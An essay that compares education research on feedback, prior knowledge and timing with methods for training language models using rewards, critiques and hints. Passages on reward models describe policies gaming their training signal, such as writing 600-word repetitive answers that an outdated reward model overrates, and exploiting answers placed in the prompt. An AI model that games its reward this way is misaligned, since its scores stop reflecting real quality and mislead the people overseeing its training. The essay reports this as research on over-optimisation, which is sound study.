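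Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in a policy. When they gave it the correct answer to each training problem, its training accuracy rose sharply, but its accuracy on new problems was about the same as with rewards alone. The policy had learned to use the answer in the prompt, which didn't help on test problems that came without one.

In their alternative method, the policy criticised and revised its own earlier attempts without knowing whether they were right. Trained this way, the smaller model averaged 44.3% on the same four tests and the larger one 64.0%, again about 2 points higher than with rewards alone. The critiques contained no information from outside the policy, so the gain is some evidence that self-explanation helps, although the policy also had to write more, which could account for some of the gain.

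Giving a policy the answer can sometimes help it learn. GOLF improved a policy's performance in mathematics with only a verdict and the correct answer as feedback, perhaps because the policy then practised its successful revisions with the feedback removed. Li and colleagues' method, by contrast, trains the policy on responses with the feedback still in view. A teacher could do something similar to GOLF by showing a student the solution, taking it away and asking her to solve the problem again.

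In both settings, an answer can improve practice without improving later performance, and answers seem to be more useful with the steps or reasons attached. The trials with students conflict on whether learners should have to struggle first, and the experiments with policies don't test this directly.

### Unused feedback, motivation and self-regard

Students often decline help that might have benefited them. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, studied 885 college students who were training as tutors. In some lessons, the trainees could ask a language model to explain what was wrong with their answers. They did so in about a third of those lessons, and offering the explanations did not raise average test scores. After adjusting for which trainees tended to ask for help, Thomas and colleagues found benefits of 0.28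 and 0.33 standard deviations in two of the seven lessons.

Better feedback doesn't always lead students to revise more. *Generative AI offers more but students revise less* (2026) reports a trial with 70 graduate students in which a language model that reasoned before commenting wrote better feedback than teachers did, but students revised their essays less in response to it.

Part of the reason may be how feedback makes students feel. Wisniewski and colleagues found that 21% of feedback's effects on motivation were negative, and that most of these came from rewards and punishments that carried little information. In the trial by Cao and colleagues, students who felt more encouraged scored higher, other things being equal. But the trial did not assign students to feel encouraged, so they may have felt that way because they were doing well. Any benefit from encouragement was too small to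 offset the other disadvantages of receiving hints first.

A reward model has no evident counterpart to any of this. It doesn't choose which critiques to read during training, and it has no self-esteem that a low mark could threaten. The tone of a critique can still affect its scores, because it may learn that harsh words usually accompany bad answers, but this is a learned association, not discouragement. Li and colleagues found that policies sometimes ignore feedback, but they attribute this to the rewards available. Kluger and DeNisi's theory therefore doesn't help explain why critiques sometimes made Ye and colleagues' reward models less accurate.

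## How prior knowledge changes the gain

Even an accurate, specific comment may not help a student who already knows the point it makes. Suppose the algebra student has expanded brackets every day for a month and now solves 3(x − 2) = 12 without pausing, but her teacher still writes "the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket" beside each answer. The three explanations imply different results, though these are again inferences.

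On the information view, the comment rules out only what the student has already ruled out, so it should be useless but harmless. Cognitive load theory implies that it could do harm, because reading the comment and checking it against what she knows takes up working memory, even though she has no search left to shorten. Song and colleagues' derivation for policies doesn't include this extra load, so help only becomes less useful as the policy succeeds more often.

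If students learn by explaining things to themselves, the gain should be largest for those with a medium level of knowledge. A student who understands every line has no gaps to fill, and one who doesn't know what x stands for can't work out why the 2 in 2(x + 5) multiplies both terms. *Learning From Multiple Representations* makes a similar argument about textbooks that highlight key words and parts of diagrams. Learners who don't know what the highlighted words mean can't connect them to anything, so those with a medium level of knowledge should benefit most.

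### Worked examples that stop helping

Psychologists use the term expertise reversal when help that benefits novices does nothing for learners who know more, or harms them. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) traces this research to the mid-1990s and notes that the findings fit work begun in the 1960s on matching teaching methods to students' aptitudes. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of one kind of task, relative to other learners, so a 14-year-old who can expand brackets may count as an expert.

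*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024) describes an experiment with 42 Year 9 students at a girls' school in Sydney. The students took a pretest in coordinate geometry, and the researchers split them at the median score into a more knowledgeable half and a less knowledgeable half. They then randomly assigned the students in each half to one of two lessons with the same eight problems. In one lesson, students solved all eight. In the other, the four odd-numbered problems were worked examples with full solutions, and students solved the other four.

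On the final test, the less knowledgeable students did significantly better after worked examples than after practice. Among the more knowledgeable students, the two lessons produced no significant difference. This suggests a lost benefit rather than harm, which all three explanations can account for. But the evidence for that loss is weak, because each of the four groups had only about ten students. A comparison that small would detect a true advantage of half a standard deviation only about a fifth of the time.

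He-Yueya and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to predict the test scores of 120 invented students, and the predictions followed the same pattern. They acknowledge that the model's training data probably included descriptions of such studies, so the match adds little evidence about real students.

### Sixty studies of support and prior knowledge

In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers from Learning & the Brain, students with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support (d = 0.505), while those with more prior knowledge learned more with less support (d = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support would outscore about 69% of novices with low support, but the average knowledgeable student with high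 support would outscore only about 33% of similar students with low support.

Knowledgeable students may do worse with more support because it replaces useful practice, even if reading what they already know does no harm in itself. A lesson with less support often gives students something else to do. In the Sydney experiment, students without worked examples solved twice as many problems.

The reversal was larger in older students and strongest in higher education, although few of the studies took place in primary schools. It was smaller in languages and the humanities. Learning & the Brain also suggests a reason unrelated to working memory: close guidance may make knowledgeable students feel less independent and so less motivated.

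No exact line separates low from high knowledge, and many researchers split students at the median pretest score. *The influence of the order and congruency* warns that this makes statistical tests less sensitive, and that the two halves may hardly differ if everyone in the sample has similar knowledge. These faults are more likely to hide a reversal than to create one. Comparing only two groups also can't show whether students in the middle gain most, as the self-explanation view implies.

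Some findings suggest that learners need some knowledge before they can use help. The same paper describes a study of erroneous examples in which students with very little prior knowledge learned more from correct examples, while those with a lot learned more from incorrect ones. This makes sense if a student must know the right step to explain why another is wrong. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* (2026) cites one study in which worked examples of mathematical argument were most helpful to students who knew more, and another in which worked examples of complex problem solving were more helpful to students who knew less.

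### Feedback for children who had just learned a method

Students who score higher on a pretest may also be more motivated or more intelligent, so a fairer test randomly chooses which students get the prior knowledge. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an experiment that did this with 93 students, using written explanations in a computer program about statistics. The researchers made some students "experts" by adding examples and illustrations to their introductory text. They found expertise reversal when students had to apply the material to something new, but not when they only had to remember it.

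In *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015) also assigned prior knowledge at random, and gave children the same amount of practice with and without feedback. Their first experiment involved 108 second- and third-graders who could not solve any of four problems like 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. Children often add up all the numbers and write 15, because they take the equals sign as an instruction to calculate. The researchers taught half the children to add up one side and then count up from the number on the other side until the totals matched. The rest spent the time comparing sums. All the children then solved the same 12 problems, and half of each group were told after each problem whether their answer was right.

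The table shows their average scores on a test of similar problems taken straight afterwards. It leaves out nine untaught children who had found a correct method themselves before the practice began.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Not taught the method | 50% | 18% |
| Taught the method | 62% | 81% |

Feedback nearly tripled the untaught children's scores but lowered the taught children's by 19 points. Both differences were statistically significant. The taught children had learned the method only minutes earlier and still made mistakes with it, so they were not experts.

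Feedback seems to have helped the untaught children by getting them to abandon a bad method. Without it, 9 of the 22 children used the same wrong method on each of the nine hardest practice problems. None of the children who received feedback did.

The amount of information in the feedback doesn't explain why one group gained and the other lost. Among the children who received feedback, those who had been taught the method used a correct method on 77% of the hardest practice problems, and the others did so on 30%. If the children also got the right answer at these rates, and couldn't tell which of their answers were right, then being told whether an answer was right gave the taught children about 0.78 bits of information and the untaught children about 0.88.

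In a second experiment, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson taught the method to all the children and gave some of them the correct answers, either after each problem or at the end. Both feedback groups were less likely than the no-feedback group to get every problem right on the final test. They also scored about 12 points lower on questions about what the equals sign means and how equations work. An earlier paper, *The Effects of Feedback During Exploratory Mathematics Problem Solving*, had found a similar pattern in children with more and less prior knowledge, including when the feedback was about their method.

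### Why the taught children did worse

Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson think the feedback may have overloaded the taught children with information they already had. Their measurements don't support this. On a scale from 1 to 4, taught children rated the first experiment's problems about equally difficult with feedback (2.1) and without it (2.3). Untaught children found them harder with feedback (2.7) than without it (2.1), but learned much more. The researchers point out that cognitive load is hard to measure in children, so the ratings can't rule out overload.

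Feedback may also have made the taught children doubt a method that worked. In the second experiment, those who received the answer after each problem tried an average of 1.0 different wrong methods, compared with 0.4 for those who received no feedback. A child who uses the right method but slips in the arithmetic will learn that her answer is wrong and may blame the method. But such slips occurred on only 6% of practice problems in the first experiment, and leaving out the children who made more than one did not change the results. A change of method during practice also cannot explain why feedback at the end did harm.

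Another possibility is that the children started thinking about themselves instead of the problem, as in Kluger and DeNisi's theory. When Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson asked the children in the second experiment whether they felt smart and good at the task, most children in every group chose the positive answer. Because the answers varied so little, they could hardly have shown a difference between the groups.

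*Is that correct?* (Fyfe, 2015), a dissertation, provides better evidence from two further experiments on children who had learned the method. Feedback again did harm in a classroom, but it helped when a computer delivered it with no researcher present. The computer's feedback should have been just as redundant as a person's, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation. However, these results come from separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

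If the harm came from having an adult judge their answers, it has no obvious counterpart in a language model. The harm may also not extend to critiques, because the feedback in these experiments was a verdict or a correct answer, without reasons.

### What a reversal would look like in a model

A pretest measures what a student knows before a lesson. Researchers who compare language models usually have only proxies for prior knowledge, such as a model's size, release date or earlier training. A newer model may know more mathematics and also follow instructions more closely, and either could change how it responds to help. In Ye and Benton's experiments, for example, rubrics helped Qwen but not Haiku, though the two models also had different tasks.

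Help could stop benefiting stronger models for at least three reasons, each of which should leave a different pattern in the results.

| Reason | How a stronger model does with help | What should restore the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| True reversal | Worse than the same model without help, even though the help is accurate and clear | Nothing, as long as the model already knows what the help says |
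| Ceiling | About the same as without help, because few mistakes remain | Harder problems |
| Mismatch of style | Worse or no better with one form of help | The same advice in another form |

In Ye and colleagues' study, critiques often made Command R less accurate, which comes closest to a true reversal. But the model's earlier training had probably not included answers with critiques attached, so the unfamiliar format could have caused the drop.

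### Rules that stopped helping

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three OpenAI models on maths word problems. The models received the problem alone, with a request to think step by step, or with a request to show each step while following strict rules. The rules allowed only the numbers and relationships in the problem, not common sense or outside knowledge.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini (100 problems) | GPT-4o (100 problems) | GPT-5 (1,317 problems) |
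|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 86% | 88% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 96.36% |
| Step by step with strict rules | 93% | 97% | 94.00% |

Khan calls the change a "Prompting Inversion" because the strict rules were the best prompt for the two older models but did worse than the simpler request on GPT-5. GPT-5 made 79 mistakes with the rules, the same number as with no help, so this is not a true reversal.

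A ceiling on GPT-5's performance doesn't explain the result either, because it should have stopped both kinds of help from working. Asking the models to think step by step removed 36% of GPT-4o mini's mistakes, 42% of GPT-4o's and 39% of GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 had fewer left to correct. The rules removed 50% of GPT-4o mini's mistakes, 75% of GPT-4o's and none of GPT-5's.

The data fit a mismatch better, and Khan's examples suggest how it arose. In one problem, Suzy's phone is one year old and Ben's is "two times older". With the simpler prompt, GPT-5 concluded that Ben's phone is two years old, as the problem intended. With the rules, it added two years to Suzy's one and got three. The rules banned common sense, which is bad advice for problems written in everyday English, and GPT-5 may have followed them more faithfully than the older models did. If so, the rules caused trouble because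 they were inaccurate, not because they repeated what the model already knew.

The evidence for the older models is weak. Khan ran each prompt only once per problem, and the rules' lead over the simpler prompt on GPT-4o comes from four problems out of 100. One response presented as a GPT-4o failure ends in the right answer. Khan also tested only prompts, so the results don't show what a model would learn from such help.

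### Stronger models on harder problems

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* tested models on problems hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. After each wrong answer, a teacher model with private information, such as the correct solution, wrote a hint, and the tested model tried again. A check found that the teacher might have revealed the solution in only 0.3% of cases.

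Larger Gemini 2.5 models generally did better than smaller ones over several rounds of hints, and GPT-5 did better than the largest of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied maths problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same share on the first attempt, but GPT-5 improved more with feedback. First-attempt accuracy works much like a pretest, so a difference in prior knowledge is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 gained more.

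These results are the opposite of expertise reversal, since stronger models generally did better with help. But the tests had no group that retried without hints, and a stronger model may simply make better use of extra attempts.

Smaller models sometimes did not benefit from a hint. In one example, the teacher told Gemini 2.5 Flash exactly which term in its calculation to cancel and how to find the correction, but the model repeated its previous answer word for word, without any further reasoning. With a very small model, Hübotter and colleagues' method also did worse than rewards alone.

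A model might fail in this way because it lacks the background knowledge needed to use the hint, like the pupil who doesn't know what x stands for. Or it might have that knowledge but have had little practice in revising its judgments. More training in how to use feedback should solve the second problem but not the first.

### Training a model to use feedback

Two papers from February 2026 tried this, and they have several authors in common. Both turn ordinary maths problems into lessons:

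1. The student model tries to solve a problem.
2. If it fails, a teacher model that can see the solution gives it a hint without revealing the answer.
3. The student tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. Training rewards the student if the conversation ends in a correct answer.

The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution and not from knowing more mathematics.

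Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, used hints to train Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 competition problems. They compared it with a copy that learned from single attempts and had four times as many attempts at each problem. The two copies did about equally well on their first attempts at new problems, but the one trained with hints then took a lead that widened over later attempts. It kept improving for up to ten attempts, although its training conversations had stopped at four.

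The two copies had about the same prior knowledge, as measured by their first attempts, yet one gained more from the same teacher. The ability to use feedback is therefore at least partly separate from knowledge of the subject. Cook and colleagues also gave the models maths problems one piece at a time. The original model solved 62.7% of these problems, the copy trained on single attempts solved 63.7%, and the copy trained with hints solved 69.9%. Both trained copies solved about 94% when they saw each problem whole.

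Training the model to use feedback in maths also helped it use feedback on its programs, and vice versa. The teacher's strength made little difference during this training but mattered more at test time, when stronger teachers gave more useful hints to a Gemma model that had not been trained this way. A learner can apparently practise using feedback with a teacher no stronger than itself, even though it benefits from a better one later.

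*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* reports similar results for a larger model. After training on maths conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2 when both received hints. Flash's average score with hints on three tests outside maths rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, and two-thirds of that rise came from one test of language puzzles. Training on single attempts left the average unchanged.

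The trained model also did better on most of ten other tasks that had no teacher, including mazes and Wordle. Some of what it learned may therefore be a general ability to work through tasks with several steps, rather than a specific ability to use feedback. When the researchers also trained models to predict the teacher's hints, the models could criticise and correct their own work, and they did better this way than with hints from a teacher that could see the solution.

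These gains suggest that Flash already had the knowledge to use many of the hints it had ignored. But a model that has learned to defer to its teacher may also defer to a mistaken one, a risk the paper raises but does not test. The improvement in each answer also lasts only for the conversation. Neither paper trained a reward model or tried the method on a very small model.

A comparable attempt with students was less successful. *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* describes a programme that taught students to connect a text with its illustrations, but it brought no overall benefit. Students with enough prior knowledge of the topic remembered more after the training, but it had no effect on those with too little, or even hindered them. Gemma was better prepared than those students, since it could already solve 92% of Cook and colleagues' maths problems when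 it saw them whole.

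## How the timing of feedback changes the gain

How much feedback helps depends on when the student reads it. Suppose the algebra teacher writes "the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket" on a student's homework and returns it two weeks later. By then the student may have forgotten the problem or learned the rule from someone else. The same sentence might have prevented the mistake if she had read it before she started. If she could keep it beside her in the exam, she wouldn't have to remember it.

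Timing therefore raises four separate questions, each with a counterpart in model training.

| Question | For the algebra student | For a policy or reward model |
|---|---|---|
| How long after an attempt does feedback arrive? | Her homework comes back the next day or the next week | An expert grades an answer after few or many training updates |
| Does help come before or after the attempt? | She studies examples and then solves problems, or the reverse | Training starts with demonstrations or with trial and error |
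| Is the feedback about current work? | The comment concerns a mistake she still makes, or one she has stopped making | The labels concern answers by the current policy, or by an earlier version |
| Is the help still there at the test? | She can or can't use her notes | The prompt does or doesn't contain a critique |

### How long students wait

Reviews of the research usually advise teachers to give feedback as soon as possible. *ManyClasses 1*, published in 2021, tested this advice in 38 college classes across a range of subjects. Students received feedback on their assignments either immediately or a few days later, and the researchers compared their scores on later assessments. The study included 2,081 students, according to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021).

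The estimated effect of timing was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a large average advantage for either timing is very unlikely. The researchers had also chosen 40 characteristics of classes and students that might change the effect, and none clearly did. They saw hints that delay might help slightly in some kinds of class, but the sample contained few of these. Both groups received feedback, so the result doesn't mean that the feedback was useless.

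Two smaller experiments favoured delay. Mullet, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences*, studied an engineering course with weekly online homework. The software released the same detailed solutions either just after the deadline or a week later. In the first experiment, with 24 students, one section of the course got quick feedback and the other got it late. In the second, 36 students alternated between the two from week to week, which is a fairer test because it compares each student with herself.

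| Exam questions answered correctly | Feedback after the deadline | Feedback a week later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 84% | 92% |
| Second experiment, homework due 1–2 weeks before the exam | 67% | 81% |
| Second experiment, homework due 3–4 weeks before the exam | 63% | 81% |

The figures for the second experiment cover only students who had to open the feedback to get credit. These students opened it for 94% of problems, while students who could choose opened it for 47%. The advantage of delay was smaller when opening the feedback was optional (d = 0.23, compared with 0.57 when it was required), although that difference could be due to chance. Mullet and colleagues suggest that earlier classroom studies favoured quick feedback partly because students didn't bother to read comments that came late.

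In the first experiment, however, students looked at immediate feedback an average of 4.1 days after submitting their answers, compared with 11.6 days for delayed feedback. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about comments that appear as soon as a student finishes a problem. In the second experiment, 90% of the students who answered a survey "highly preferred" immediate feedback, and none preferred the delay.

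### Spacing and forgetting

A comment that arrives a week late also arrives a week closer to the exam, so students have less time to forget it. Lu, Sales and Heffernan (2021) warn in *Immediate versus delayed feedback learning* that this may explain earlier results in favour of delay, and they kept the gap between feedback and test constant in their own study. Mullet and colleagues checked for the same problem by comparing homework due shortly before the exam with homework due long before it. If the shorter gap explained the advantage of delayed feedback, that advantage should have shrunk for the older homework, where a week matters less. It was 14 points for the recent homework and 18 for the older. The groups were small, but the result doesn't support this explanation.

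Another possibility is that delay gives students time to forget their mistakes. A student who has just written 3x − 2 = 12 still remembers that line, and it may interfere with her memory of the correct one. Mullet and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the exams contained new problems on which the old wrong answers were unlikely to come up. When other researchers showed people their original mistakes alongside delayed feedback, it did not impair their memory of the correct answers.

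Spacing is a better candidate. People usually remember more when they study something twice with a gap in between than twice in a row, and a solution that arrives a week later works as a second study session. This fits the engineering course, where students had already answered 70% to 83% of the homework questions correctly, so much of the feedback went over things they had got right. It is less clear how spacing could explain why delay sometimes helps people with questions they first got wrong. If spacing is the explanation, a teacher could get much the same benefit by returning comments at once and setting a review problem a week later.

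If spacing had a strong effect, the delayed group in *ManyClasses 1* should have had at least a small advantage, though the delays there were only a few days. *ManyClasses 1*, the larger study, is the better guide for an ordinary class because its classes varied much more than two semesters of one engineering course.

### Why hours mean nothing to a model

When a policy is not being trained, its parameters don't change, so it can't forget a mistake, lose track of what it was doing or benefit from a rest. If an expert takes a week to grade 1,000 stories and the developers pause training until the grades arrive, the result will be the same as if the expert had finished in a minute. Delay makes no difference within a conversation either, because the model reads the same text whether the user took a second or a month to type it.

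Delay matters only if the model learns something else in the meantime. Suppose the developers make 500 more training updates before the grades come back. The grades then apply to stories written by an earlier version of the model, and the current version may have lost some of that version's faults and developed new ones.

While a student waits, time passes, she forgets some of what she learned, and she learns other things. Researchers can separate these factors in a model. The closest equivalent of spacing would be to vary the number of updates on other material between two encounters with the same example. Any effect of that spacing could not be due to the passage of time itself.

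### Solving first or studying first

Research on worked examples suggests that novices should study a method before they practise it. The psychologist Manu Kapur argues for the reverse order, which he calls productive failure. In an algebra class, students would first invent their own ways to solve 3(x − 2) = 12, and most would fail. The teacher would then compare their attempts with the standard method. According to Kapur, the failed attempts make students recall what they know, notice gaps in their knowledge and pay attention to the parts of the method that matter.

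A 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried to solve problems before instruction understood concepts better and were better at transferring what they learned to new problems than students who had instruction first, with an average effect of g = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The order made no difference to how well students carried out procedures (g = −0.03). Children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better on average with instruction first.

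There are several reasons to treat the 0.36 with caution. Sinha and Kapur looked for studies among articles that cited at least one of five papers on productive failure, so they may have missed work by researchers outside that tradition. In 85 of the comparisons, whole classes followed one order or the other, and the groups could differ in their teachers or materials. The effects were larger when lessons included more of the features that Kapur recommends, such as group work and teaching that builds on students' own solutions. Some of the gain may come from these features rather than the order.

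Sinha and Kapur also report an estimate of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias. Correcting for missing studies normally lowers an average, because those studies tend to have disappointing results. Their method used only statistically significant results, so the higher figure mainly describes studies in which the approach worked.

Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, argue that few studies in this field change only the order of teaching and problem solving, though they list five that do and that favour solving first. They ran two experiments, with 64 and 71 Australian pupils aged about ten. The pupils learned to work out which light bulb was the most efficient from the energy each took in and the light it gave out. Some had a lecture before solving problems, and the others had it afterwards. The pupils who had the lecture first did better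 on similar problems. When the researchers added another step to the task, the lecture-first pupils also did better on unfamiliar problems.

Cognitive load theory predicts this, because a calculation with eight linked parts leaves a beginner little spare memory to learn from her attempts. But Ashman and colleagues tested children of an age for which Sinha and Kapur also found no benefit from solving first, so the results conflict less than the two teams' views. Ashman and colleagues also point out that a strict comparison can produce odd lessons. In one of Kapur's experiments, students who had already learned the standard method had to spend a long time solving a single problem in several ways.

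Prior knowledge doesn't settle which order is better either. In *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?*, He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025) gave the same biochemistry material to 367 students in an introductory biology course and 138 in a more advanced one. Within each course, they randomly assigned students to receive instruction either before or after trying to solve problems. The beginners did better on similar problems when they tried to solve problems first, and the advanced students did better when they had instruction first. Neither order helped with very different problems.

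Teachers who reduce help as students learn more would expect the opposite results. The results don't fit productive failure well either, since its supporters expect solving first to help both groups. He and colleagues note that even the advanced students had probably not learned how to solve this type of problem, which could explain why they still needed instruction but not why the beginners did better without it.

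*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a related meta-analysis of 118 comparisons, casts some doubt on the importance of failure itself. It reports that helping students during the first round of problem solving made no significant difference to what they learned afterwards (g = −0.08). If students had to struggle alone to benefit, help should have reduced the gain. It seems more likely that they benefit from thinking about the problem before they hear the answer, which fits the self-explanation view.

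### Demonstrations and practice in model training

InstructGPT's developers put demonstrations first, and this order has a practical reason. The usual group method learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so a policy that failed at everything before seeing a demonstration would still have the same parameters when it saw one. By contrast, a student who has failed for 20 minutes has at least found out which ideas don't work.

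Productive failure therefore has no counterpart in a policy that learns only from correct-or-incorrect scores, but it might have one if the failures lead to written feedback. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods for helping policies that get stuck. HINT adds a general hint after unsuccessful attempts and has the policy try again. GHPO reveals part of a correct solution, and StepHint reveals the first few steps of one. These methods differ in how much they reveal as well as in when they help, so comparing them wouldn't show whether order matters.

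A direct test would train two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations and the same practice problems, in opposite orders. The problems would have to be easy enough for the copy that practised first to solve some of them. Researchers would also need to account for forgetting, since neural networks tend to lose some of what they learned early when later training conflicts with it. The copy that finished with practice might score higher simply because its practice was more recent.

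### Correcting a step or waiting for the answer

A teacher who watches a student work can correct the second line before the student writes the third. If the teacher waits, the student may spend the rest of the attempt correctly solving the wrong equation, 3x − 2 = 12. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the learner gets each one right 90% of the time. She will finish without a mistake only about 35% of the time, and on average about three and a half of the ten steps will come after her first mistake. If someone stops her at each mistake and lets her try that step once more, again with a 90% chance of success, she will finish correctly about 90% of the time.

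When a student makes a mistake while speaking, a language teacher can correct it immediately or wait until the end of the task. *Optimal timing of treatment for errors in second language learning*, a systematic review, covers 14 studies that compared the two. Eight favoured immediate correction, five found no difference and one favoured waiting. Another study compared feedback straight after a set of 40 responses with feedback 24 hours later, and found no significant difference. The choice between correcting during the task and correcting afterwards may matter more than how long the student waits once the task is over.

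The evidence from models mostly concerns how detailed the feedback is, rather than when it arrives. *Let's Verify Step by Step* found that labels on each step produced better reward models than labels on the final answer, but the labels were for finished solutions. The step labels added information about where a mistake was, without arriving any sooner. Jia and colleagues' theory, in which a single total reward can be nearly as informative as a reward for each step, also concerns completed attempts.

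To measure the effect of timing, researchers could have a critic interrupt one policy with a comment at its first wrong step, then let it continue from there. A second policy would get the same comment only after finishing its solution. The interrupted policy would waste less computation and more often begin the later steps from correct work. But it might learn to rely on interruptions that it won't get during testing.

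### Feedback on answers the policy no longer writes

A reward model learns from answers that some version of the policy wrote. Suppose those answers were between 50 and 200 words long, and judges usually preferred the longer ones because they were more complete. The reward model may learn that longer is better, which is a fair guide within that range. As the policy trains on the reward model's scores, it may begin to write 600-word answers full of repetition. The judges would dislike these, but the reward model hasn't been trained on judgements of such answers, so it keeps giving them high scores.

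More labels of the same kind may not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the standard method can fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited data. A reward model too simple to match the judge everywhere will tend to match her most closely on the answers it sees most often, which come from the original policy.

The same paper reuses the old labels but gives more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write:

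weight = probability under the current policy / probability under the original policy

Suppose 10% of the old pairs contain cautious answers, while the policy now writes cautious answers 60% of the time. Each cautious pair then gets a weight of 6, and each of the others gets a weight of 0.44. With repeated reweighting, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers, and the policy reached a higher final reward without any new labels. But reweighting cannot add information about a kind of answer that the original policy never wrote.

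Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) finds the same weakness in these methods, because the policy is trained on another model's answers and then has to generate its own.

Students' mistakes change too, but a student can often tell when a comment is out of date. If she has since learned to expand brackets, she can skip advice on how to do it. She can also apply a comment on last month's homework to a new problem, as the engineering students did. A reward model doesn't adjust to changes in the policy unless someone gives it newer examples.

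### Fresh labels against fixed ones

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes how Tang and colleagues compared training on fixed preference data with training on new answers from the policy as it changed. The policies trained on new answers won more often. Those trained on fixed data were better at identifying which of two answers people preferred, but wrote worse answers. Neither changing the training loss nor using larger models removed the gap. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold reduction in labels also came partly from updating the policy as each batch of choices arrived.

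Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers collect fresh labels several times. Each of their four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts.
2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human judges, chose the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on the labels.
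4. They trained the policy on its scores.

Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. For most versions of the method, the policy improved little after the third round. Starting each round from the original policy was the safest choice, because a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover.

The reward models did much better when they learned from the labels of every round than when they learned from only the latest ones, so old labels evidently kept some of their value. By the fourth round, though, a reward model trained on every round had four times as many labels, and part of its advantage may have come from quantity. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and labels could go out of date at quite a different rate with a large model.

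Fresh feedback was also needed with written gradings. Ye and Benton could close the whole gap with a fresh policy only by using reward models that had learned from later rounds.

### Critics that change with the policy

A critic's feedback can also become outdated as the policy improves. Early in training, a policy that shops online for users may fail because it never opens a product page, and general advice will help. Later, it may fail because it chooses the wrong size, but a critic trained on the early failures may keep giving advice that the policy no longer needs.

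Li and colleagues found that when they froze the critic, its comments became less useful as the policy improved. In their own method, ECHO, the critic writes several comments on one attempt, the policy makes a new attempt with each, and both models learn from the results. The critic's reward depends on the scores before and after the revision. Leaving out a small constant, it is:

reward = ln((1 − score before) / (1 − score after))

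The critic receives a reward of 0.06 for raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15, but 0.69 for raising one from 0.90 to 0.95. It therefore has an incentive to find small faults once the policy has stopped making large ones.

On four tests that included online shopping and science experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 77.9 with ECHO and 70.6 with scores alone. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 79.0, compared with 74.1. These gains come both from having critiques and from keeping the critic up to date, so the comparison with the frozen critic is better evidence about timing.

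Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found something similar in creative writing and research reports. They rewarded a critic for identifying a real weakness if the policy then followed its advice and that part of the answer improved. Alternating between training the critic and training the policy worked better than training the critic once and keeping it fixed. On one writing test, alternating training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.3 to 76.7.

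Kim and colleagues also tested why a good critique might not help. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one, a language-model judge rated the critiques more highly, but on average the same policy barely followed them any better or improved any more. When they gave identical critiques to a larger policy, it improved much more. So a critique can be accurate but too difficult for the policy to use yet, and it may be redundant after more training. Teachers similarly consider what a student can use when they decide which of several mistakes to mention first.

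### When the help is gone

Students usually take tests without the help they had during practice. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects students who practise with a chatbot. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes their autumn 2023 trial at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their textbooks and notes.

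| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with textbooks and notes | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | Little or no loss |

The figures for practice and for the drop in test scores come from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch. GPT Tutor's hints largely prevented the harm, but students who used it did not score better on the test even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems, so success during practice was a very poor measure of learning.

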